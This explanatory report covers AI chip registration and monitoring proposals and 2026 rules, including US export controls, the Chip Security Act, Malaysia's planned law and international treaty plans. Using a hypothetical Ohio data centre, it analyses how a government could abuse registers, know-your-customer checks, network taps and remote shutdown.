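# AI chip registration and monitoring: the risk of government overreach

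## What do AI chip registers record, and what does monitoring add?

An AI chip register is an official record of who owns the specialised processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, and where the owners keep them. Researchers began proposing such registers in 2023, some to help the United States stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, others to help governments enforce safety rules on AI developers. Many of the proposals add monitoring, meaning continuing checks on where a chip is, who rents it or what work it does. A few would let officials disable chips remotely. Governments could abuse these powers, as supporters of chip regulation have themselves warned. The proposals would give officials widely differing powers, though all are often called "registration" or "tracking".

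### Why regulators look to chips

Here, an AI chip means a high-end processor built for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Gaming computers contain related chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes the two by the speed of the links between chips. Fast links let hundreds or thousands of data-centre processors work on a single model for weeks or months. Developers use AI chips for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The processing power the chips supply is usually called compute.

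*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why a government can regulate compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. First, large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need big buildings, cooling and a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Second, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Third, officials can count chips and measure how many operations a second each one performs. Fourth, very few firms make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricated the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relied on.

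Software is much harder to control. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm, dataset or set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) can easily copy it, and the publisher cannot recover the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. AI development also requires skilled people, but privacy and freedom of association limit what a state may track about them.

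The case for tracking chips weakens over time because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. A count of chips is therefore a better guide to who can build the most advanced models than to who can build a dangerous one. Shavit adds that buyers already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many of which lacked the security features that monitoring would need, and that governments might not even be able to locate them.

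### Where the idea came from and what an entry would hold

The register began as a list of chips for inspectors to sample from. Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify that nobody had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. Under that scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data and settings. An inspector picks chips at random and checks that each snapshot matches a transcript. The inspector can conclude little from the sample without knowing of every chip, so Shavit proposed a "chip owner directory" that links each chip's unique identifier to its final owner and is updated when the owner resells or damages the chip. Individual buyers could be left out as long as they held only a small fraction of the chips.

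An essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, brought the idea to a wider audience. It named a government agency as the most plausible keeper of the registry and suggested that anyone with a large number of chips should also "preregister" training runs. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper by Fist and Grunewald. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits that paper with proposing that owners report the possession, transfer and decommissioning of chips to support export controls.

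In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an international chip register, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to an auditable ledger. They added that governments would first have to address how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse the information. Two months later, Cheng's *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024) set out an American version under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

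These two origins matter for the question of overreach. An agency that hunts smugglers needs to know who has a chip and where it is, while an agency that enforces safety rules also needs to know what the chip is doing.

*ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, which proposes an international non-profit registrar, gives the fullest account of a registry entry. An entry would begin when the manufacturer reports a new chip's identifier and technical details. At each sale the buyer, and preferably the seller too, would confirm the change of owner, for example within seven days. A company would have to name the people who really control it, so that nobody could hide behind a shell company. The entry would also note when a chip is destroyed, lost or stolen. When a chip passes to a low-risk owner, such as an individual gamer, detailed tracking would stop, but a trace such as the retailer's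 order number would remain. The registrar would publish everything by default. That would deny officials any private advantage from the data, but competitors and thieves could see it too.

OHGOOD would log rentals as well as sales, because AI companies often rent their chips from cloud providers, so the register would name those providers' customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry that also stores where each chip is in use and for what declared purpose. Auditors would read utilisation logs, and software would flag any project that used more compute than it declared. Such a registry monitors how chips are used, so the fields listed in a bill or treaty draft are a better guide than its title to what the system would do.

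### Five levels of power

An imaginary case helps distinguish the powers. A cloud company owns a data centre in Ohio with 10,000 H100s. It rents 2,000 of them to a small firm that is training a model to search leaked government documents for a newspaper. An official in Washington wants to know about this and perhaps stop it.

**A record of owners.** In the scheme that Cheng evaluated for the research group Convergence Analysis, chip makers register what they produce and owners report transfers. Nvidia and AMD held over 95 per cent of the market, so two or three American vendors would make nearly all the registrations. The official learns that the cloud company has 10,000 H100s and who sold them. The small firm does not appear unless the register logs rentals. The official can require the company to file, correct its entry and account for missing chips, under threat of fines or prosecution.

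Enforcing a register may also affect people who own no AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would check declarations against manufacturers' sales records and send inspectors into buildings, possibly including every aluminium smelter, to check for hidden data centres. A register also makes existing powers easier to use. The Asterisk essay points out that the US government shut down Silk Road, an illicit online market, by finding the data centres that hosted it, and could halt a training run in a similar way. The legal power to do so would have to come from another statute, but officials could use the register to locate the data centre.

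**Location verification** is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, which was still moving through the US Congress in April 2026 according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes this verification as a condition of export, so it would apply to the Ohio data centre only if Congress extended it to chips used in the US. The official would then learn that the 10,000 chips are in Ohio and would notice if 500 stopped responding. The official could demand an explanation or send an inspector, but would still know nothing about the small firm or its model.

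That restraint depends on what happens when a check fails. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests chips that must securely attest to their location "in order to function". Such a chip would stop working if it failed the check, so whoever decides which locations are valid could also shut it down.

**Know-your-customer checks** require a cloud provider to establish who its customers are, as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a provider might collect: a customer's directors and board, the home addresses, nationalities and identity numbers of its key personnel and beneficial owners, and a general statement of what the compute is for. The provider would keep these records itself and report to the government only customers who match a "high-risk" profile. The duty would begin at about the amount of compute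 used to train GPT-4, which the small firm might never reach.

The government, however, would set both the threshold and the profile. If the small firm meets both, the official learns its name, who controls it and roughly what it is doing, and can require the cloud company to refuse service. Egan and Heim count a provider's ability to suspend access at any time as an advantage of the cloud. It also gives the official the first way to act against the tenant without affecting the other 8,000 chips.

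Monitoring can also cover workloads, the computations that customers run. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that a data-centre operator already sees how many chips a customer uses, when, and with how much internet traffic, which can be enough to tell training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-detail log in which the operator records whether each job is training or inference, its model and project, and its size. The official can compel the operator to keep this log and produce it, and learns from it that the small firm is training a model and for which project.

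Shavit's snapshots and transcripts record more detail, though they are designed to protect secrets. The developer hands over only hashes (short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would expose any later change to it), and the full comparison takes place on an isolated set of chips that both sides trust, so the inspector never reads the raw data. But the inspector does learn whether the training run obeyed the rules, and the rules can cover content. One of Shavit's examples is a test of whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks. The same method could test for leaked government documents.

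Shavit also argues that the framework limits "the risk of overreach by authoritarian Verifiers" because it cannot prevent small-scale training. That is true for people who train models on their own computers, which the scheme does not cover, but the tenant in Ohio is less protected. An inspector cannot tell from one snapshot whether it came from a large or small training run, so developers would have to keep transcripts of every run on the chips that inspectors sample. A rule aimed at the largest models would therefore require the small firm to keep a complete record of its training runs on those chips.

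**Permission to operate and remote shutdown.** Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that carries a digital licence, which a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. To shut down 2,000 chips this way, an official in Washington would need only their identifiers. The official would not have to know who the tenant is or what it is computing, get the cloud company's help, or visit Ohio. The official could also do harm through inaction, by not renewing the licences. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative and think they may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

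The five powers can't be ranked so that each includes the ones before it. Workload monitoring gives officials the most information, but remote shutdown gives them the most control and can work with hardly any information. A legislature could therefore reject all surveillance of customers and still create an off switch.

### What counts as overreach

Overreach has two senses in this debate. The first is an official using a power for an unauthorised purpose. Suppose Congress creates a register that includes chip rentals in order to catch smugglers, and an official searches it to find out who is working for a newspaper. The search would be illegal, and an auditor or a court with access to the search records could discover it.

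In the second sense of overreach, the law itself grants more power than its purpose requires. If the same anti-smuggling law let the Commerce Secretary withhold any chip's licence "in the public interest", the official could shut down the small firm's 2,000 chips without breaking any rule, and a compliance audit would find nothing wrong. Convergence Analysis describes a milder case. To track chips worldwide, the United States would have to make foreign companies report sales to one another, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as an overreach of American power and surveillance.

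Neither sense covers the ordinary cost of obeying a rule. Registration takes staff, software and time, which can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. A chip register that cost too much for what it achieved would be bad policy, but requiring a company to fill in the same form as all its competitors is not an abuse of power. It could become one if the official audited the newspaper's contractor every month and never audited the other tenants in the building.

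## Which chip-tracking rules exist or have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no government appears to require people or companies to register the AI chips they own within its borders. The tracking rules now in force apply when chips cross a border, or when a data centre abroad rents out chips covered by American export law. For almost fifteen months, the United States required domestic owners of the very largest chip clusters to report them. Malaysia is drafting a law that would require data centres to declare some of their chips. Proposals for an international agreement go much further.

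### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. Developers of the largest models also had to report their training activities, who held the model weights and the results of their safety tests. In terms of the five levels, the order combined a record of owners with a rough account of workloads.

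The rule covered very few owners. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the numerical precision assumed, so the Ohio data centre, with its 10,000 chips, would not have had to report anything.

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully withholds required information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Commerce proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither creating nor ending this domestic reporting duty took a new vote in Congress, so a later president with similar statutory authority could bring it back just as quickly.

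### The export rules of 2026

The two main American rules of 2026 come from BIS and concern foreign customers. The first, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January and covers chips of roughly the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China and Macau, but it now considers each application on its merits. BIS (2026) requires that the sale not take factory capacity away from American customers, that the recipient have adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Applicants must also account for the recipient's customer checks and remote users.

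The laboratory tests only whether the chip performs as specified, so it does not learn what a customer later runs on it. The January rule is therefore a know-your-customer check at the point of sale. By the end of the year, it applied to little trade. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

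BIS published a second, broader rule on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives the reason for the rule, which is that a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them from a data centre in another country. As an interim final rule, it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

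A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or one of 23 other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

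To find out whether it needs a licence, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses to provide this, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer in France, for example, that trains a model for a Chinese company. Katten advises data centres to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts, so private companies will do much of the checking.

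The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre begins serving a Chinese company with chips it installed years ago, it may need BIS's permission. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS can also impose the licence requirement on a particular company just by telling it that a shipment poses an unacceptable risk, which gives the agency a good deal of discretion.

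One exemption in the rule comes close to requiring workload monitoring, because someone has to establish what the chips are doing. It lets companies provide computing power without a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products to shoppers, but not for anything that generates text, images or code. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days.

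The November rule's closest equivalent to a chip register is a monthly report to BIS. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the other law-firm summaries leave it out.) For shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries, exporters file the monthly report instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists its contents as the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date.

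That list contains no serial numbers. If the Ohio company opened a branch in Malaysia and shipped 2,000 chips there, BIS would learn of the shipment but could not track individual chips afterwards from the report alone. The directory that Shavit proposed would let it do so. The company's chips in Ohio would not appear in the reports, because the rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

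The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties for breaking either rule. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each violation. The civil penalty is about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more.

It is less certain that the same Act allows BIS to regulate rented computing power at all. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the November rule "appears to assert an expansion" of the agency's authority. The law firm points out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The House passed that bill, but BIS issued its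 rule before the bill became law. This history is more relevant to the risk of overreach than the rule's present scope, because BIS seems to have extended its control from the sale of chips to their use by reinterpreting an existing law.

### The Chip Security Act

BIS knows from an export licence where a chip is supposed to go, and the Chip Security Act would require a way of checking that it stayed there. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a matching bill in the House. Their main concern was smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

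The 2025 text of the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports that exporters would also have to tell BIS about violations, such as disabled tracking. The bill let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a register. It also required the Secretary to assess other mechanisms against misuse and diversion, a description broad enough to include ways of disabling a chip.

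Cotton's bill did not specify how manufacturers should establish a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. That limit can show that a chip is not in China without revealing its street address.

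The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) compares the two texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*; she disclaims legal expertise but quotes the committee's wording at length. Commerce would have a year to act instead of 180 days. The "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the data centre would count. Commerce would choose among about four options.

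Rehman objects that a smuggler who expects a periodic audit can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The change could help guard against overreach, because an annual chip count creates no permanent channel between the chips and the government. But Congress would also leave a larger decision to Commerce, which could choose the mildest option one year and a more intrusive one later.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's version included it. The House had passed its version without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Support grew in November during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under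 investigation for export violations. In December, Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include the measure in the final package, with "minimal changes".

The negotiators had not released the final text at that point, so the public could not yet see how it treats the privacy of location data or whether it allows remote shutdown. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, which sounds close to the March version. Both earlier versions covered only chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, summed up its aim the same way: "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

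Besides the sponsors, supporters from both parties include John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who backed the Senate's chip provisions. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification, but the administration had not endorsed the bill by mid-November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

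The chip industry led the opposition. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to avoid American chips in the same way. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that attackers could fake or manipulate the location signals, or use them to find sensitive sites.

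These objections concern cost, feasibility and foreign sales far more than misuse by the US government. They also became somewhat weaker when Nvidia itself announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. Location monitoring may therefore reach many foreign data centres through Nvidia's contracts before any statute requires it.

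### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has come closest to imposing a general reporting duty on the owners of chips inside a country. It already controlled the export and transit of American AI chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres as well. The law would require companies to disclose who operates each data centre, where it is and how many graphics processors they bring in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that companies would also have to disclose their electricity use and who their largest customers are.

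The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the plan would require data centres to declare only chips subject to American export controls, and that the government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without either, officials would have to compare declared chips with electricity use. Tom's Hardware explains that this works badly because neither an H100, rated at 700 watts, nor a newer B200, rated at 1,000, necessarily draws its rated power, and cooling and other equipment add an unknown amount.

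"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of importers so that Malaysia could create records in a public registry, and he offered to tell American officials, on request, which facilities hold particular chips. A data-centre owner in Malaysia would then be reporting to two governments, only one of which is subject to Malaysian law.

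### Proposals for an international agreement

The broadest proposals aim to slow or stop the development of dangerous AI, so they must also cover domestic chips. The draft treaty mentioned earlier comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The treaty would require the registration and monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit into two standard servers. The threshold in BIS's November rule is nearly 50 times higher, and the one in Biden's order was several thousand times higher.

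MIRI's threshold would cover the Ohio data centre and probably many university laboratories. The rules would also go beyond recording who owns the chips to monitoring workloads, because the treaty restricts how people may use the chips.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, proposed a related scheme in "AI 2040: Plan A". It would register chip factories, buyers and data centres and send inspectors to check them. Of the regimes described here, only Plan A clearly includes remote shutdown. Either the United States or China could shut chips down without the other's consent, which would protect each government if the other broke the agreement. The small firm in Ohio would gain no such protection, and would have to rely on two governments, instead of one, not to shut down its chips.

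Both plans would bind countries first. Each country would have to pass its own law to punish owners who failed to register, and the limits on official power would depend heavily on how it wrote that law.

| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Who must act | What officials learn or control | Level of power | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | US owners of the largest clusters; developers of the largest models | Commerce learns cluster location and size, training activities and test results | Record of owners; some workload reporting | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
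| BIS rule, January 2026 | In force | Exporters of H200-class chips to China and Macau | BIS learns about the buyer's security, customer checks and remote users | Know-your-customer check | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| BIS interim rule, November 2026 | In force, open for comment | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | BIS learns of shipments and large customers, and can refuse licences | Know-your-customer check; limited workload reporting | As above |
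| Chip Security Act | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill; not yet law | Exporters of advanced chips | Commerce learns where exported chips are | Location verification or audits | Probably as above |
| Malaysian data-centre law | Bill expected in 2027 | Data centres with US-controlled chips | Malaysia learns operators, sites, chip numbers and power use | Record of owners; some customer data | Not announced |
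| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | Owners of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Authorities learn where chips are and how owners use them | Workload monitoring | Left to national law |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Proposal | Chip factories, buyers and data centres | Inspectors check sites; the US or China can disable chips | Remote shutdown | Left to national law |

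## How could a government misuse them?

A government could abuse chip controls in at least four ways. Officials could refuse chip owners they dislike permission to operate, or harass them, which takes only a record of who owns the chips. They could read what people ask AI systems, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. They could cut an opponent off from computing power if they had either an obedient cloud company or a way to shut chips down remotely. They could also exempt the government's own chips from limits that bind everyone else, and a record of owners would make this a little easier.

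Much of the argument in 2026 was about Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the plan, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). They include registration, inspections and remote shutdown. Buyers would also need government permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Any data centre that trained AI would have to publish basic facts about its work and prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

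### Harassing or refusing a disfavoured owner

Suppose the United States has a domestic chip register, and the owner of the Ohio data centre has given money to the president's opponent. A political appointee at BIS looks the company up and orders a count of its 10,000 chips. Technicians have replaced some failed chips without yet updating the paperwork, so inspectors find 40 that do not match their entries. Other companies get a letter asking them to correct such errors. The appointee treats this company's errors as a false filing, refers the company for prosecution and orders another count the next month.

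All of this lies within BIS's ordinary authority. The company can prove abuse only by showing that BIS treated its competitors more gently, and BIS holds those records. For the abuse to happen, the rule for choosing whom to inspect has to fail to prevent it. Picking sites by lottery would leave the appointee little room to single out a company. If the law lets BIS choose instead, an honest subordinate, an auditor or a judge has to notice the pattern.

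Registration alone doesn't let officials refuse anything, because owners only file a record. Plan A would let them refuse, because owners would need permission to resell chips and data centres would have to pass a security inspection. The term "very secure" is vague enough that an unreasonable inspector could fail almost any building. BIS can already single out one company under its export rules by telling it that a shipment poses an unacceptable risk, but only for chips that go abroad.

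Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would make nearly all AI research public, partly so that courts and outside experts could tell whether a regulator is corrupt or a company is falsely accusing an honest one. That should help in disputes over whether a training method is dangerous, since anyone could study the method. It would help less if inspectors visited one company five times and its rival once, because published code would not explain the difference. For outsiders to judge that, the government would have to publish its inspection records too.

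### Reading what people ask AI systems

Plan A would put optical taps on data-centre networks to check that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. Each tap splits off some of the light in a fibre cable, which gives the inspector a copy of the traffic without interrupting it. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) that governments would then have physical access to the unencrypted text of people's requests and the answers. Plan A predicts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI. If that is right, people will use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, and all of that will pass through the taps. 1a3orn likens this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

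Suppose the verification agency has installed taps in Ohio to look for hidden training runs. An intelligence official could ask the agency to search the traffic for the name of someone who leaked documents to the newspaper. Technicians could run the search without the cloud company or the newspaper finding out, because the taps work without their help. For this to happen, both the legal limit on what the agency may search for and the rule that it must discard whatever it does not need would have to fail.

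Neither a record of chip owners nor a location check would let a government read what people type into an AI system. The low-detail logs that some researchers propose wouldn't either, since they show whether a job is training or inference but not the text itself.

American officials can already demand recorded conversations from an AI company when they have good reason to suspect the conversations contain evidence of a crime. A commenter under 1a3orn's essay still calls hardware taps a substantial escalation. Today a dishonest official has to lie to the company about why the government wants the data, and the company may object. With access to the hardware, the official would not have to persuade anyone outside the government.

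The company can hand over only the data it keeps. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the AI provider does not store their requests or the answers. The leading American companies split over this in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which it called necessary for security. It then deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. OpenAI stayed with zero retention, although its *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. An official who went to OpenAI for such a customer's old conversations would therefore usually find nothing to seize, but a tap could copy new conversations as they happened.

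### How much would stay private under Plan A?

Plan A also promises zero data retention for consumers, and Alexander thinks people who fear surveillance should welcome this. He points out that AI companies already monitor their users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier and that about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Alexander argues that only something like Plan A would end such monitoring.

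The promise is much narrower than he suggests. 1a3orn gives Plan A's worldwide caps on the compute that companies may use for inference, in H100-equivalents:

| Treatment of requests | Cap | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | about 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | about 0.1% |
| No zero retention | 100 billion | about 99.9% |

If companies used every cap in full, about one millionth of the capacity would be fully private. Plan A's transparency rules allow true zero retention only for models behind the frontier, and they require operators to log what AI systems do in dangerous fields such as robot construction or research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs, and some logs from ordinary users, to sites where safety researchers could study them. Even the private models would have automated filters to block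 misuse.

Chips that make up a millionth of capacity could still handle more than a millionth of conversations, because a chat uses far less compute than a workforce of robots. If an H100 running a modest model produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, 100,000 H100s would produce about 8.6 trillion a day, or roughly 1,000 for each person on Earth. That is enough for everyone to ask an older model a few private questions a day. It would not help the newspaper's contractor, which needs a strong model to work through leaked documents for weeks.

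The middle category protects people less than its name implies. "Probabilistic" presumably means that operators keep a random share of requests. If they kept 1 per cent, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one kept, and could not know which.

1a3orn also complains that nobody would enforce the privacy rules. Plan A includes extensive measures to stop either government from quitting the agreement, but nothing comparable to make them honour zero retention. "They have a hope, which is not a plan," 1a3orn writes. Another commenter asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could propose the same plan without the privacy. Both governments would gain power by dropping the privacy rules, and the people who would lose by it are not part of the negotiations.

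One of Plan A's authors, replying under the essay, accepted that the two countries could begin with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version. The author argued that this was equally true of the other plans, and that Plan A would at least put advanced AI in the hands of more companies in more countries. The author also said that the plan would "still work OK" with a much larger share of private inference and without its ban on new open-weight models. If the plan can work while exposing much less of what people write, then its low cap on private inference is overreach even if officials follow every rule, because it gives governments more access than the plan's purpose requires.

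The ban on open-weight models would remove a way to avoid the taps. A company can currently run a published model on its own servers, or rent from a provider that specialises in privacy. Few people do so, but 1a3orn argues that they protect the rest, as users of strong encryption do. When many people use a private tool, the government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later becomes a target can switch to it. A commenter replied that competition might preserve privacy. European governments that shared an AI service for state secrets would insist on audits to prove that none of them was spying on the others, and the public might be able to use the same service. 1a3orn doubts that the governments would let foreigners use it.

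It may also be possible to build taps that do not reveal what people write. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the data-centre operator keeps the plaintext and the inspector receives only signed hashes of it. The inspector can later demand a random sample, which goes into a sealed computing environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. This would keep a Chinese inspector from reading American conversations. But the operator would have to store the plaintext for as long as inspectors might ask for it, which rules out zero data retention. An American official could then demand the stored text directly from the operator.

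### Cutting off an opponent, a newspaper or a region

To stop the newspaper's contractor, the Commerce Secretary first has to learn that it rents chips in Ohio, which a know-your-customer rule could reveal. The secretary then labels the firm a high-risk customer and tells the cloud company to end its service. The company can refuse and go to court, but it may be unwilling to do that for a small customer if it also needs export licences from the same secretary. If it complies, the contractor loses its chips before any judge hears the case.

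With remote shutdown, the government doesn't need the company's cooperation, so someone inside the government would have to refuse an abusive order. That could be the technician who holds the cryptographic keys or a second official whose approval the system requires. If the president can replace both, no check remains to block the order before the chips stop.

A president could also use remote shutdown to disable the chips in a whole region. The government could find them using a register that records where owners keep their chips, and location verification would make those records more reliable. During a dispute over an election result, for example, the president could let the licences of all registered chips in one state expire. This would stop the opposition's campaign software, but it might also stop systems in hospitals and banks that support the president. A quiet order against one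 firm seems more likely, because a regional shutdown would be highly visible and cause a lot of collateral damage.

Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent a mass shutdown. Either superpower could disable the other's chips, but it would lose its own too. 1a3orn doubts that this would be stable, because a country that depended less on AI chips might gain an advantage if everyone lost them, and an unstable president might shut the chips down for reasons unrelated to AI. Experts would also disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that a missile is in the air.

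Deterrence doesn't cover abuse at home either, since China would have no reason to retaliate if Washington turned off an American company's chips. The plan is also vague about when governments may forbid a use of chips. In its example, the American and Chinese presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other until both agree to a ban. 1a3orn calls this half a deal, because it has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. A company challenging an order in court can argue that it did not break a written rule, but it has a much weaker case if the order came from a bargain between two leaders. The Plan A author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal.

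### Exempting the government's own chips

The fourth abuse needs the least technology. Congress creates a chip register with a national security exemption, and the defence secretary decides which chips are exempt. The secretary moves a growing share of the government's computing under the exemption, including work with no military purpose. The government can then see what everyone else owns while hiding its own chips. The danger is greater if Congress later limits how much compute private owners may use. The government would then have the strongest AI systems, and the register would help it stop anyone else from catching up. This abuse would require legislators to grant a broad exemption and then fail to ask what it covered.

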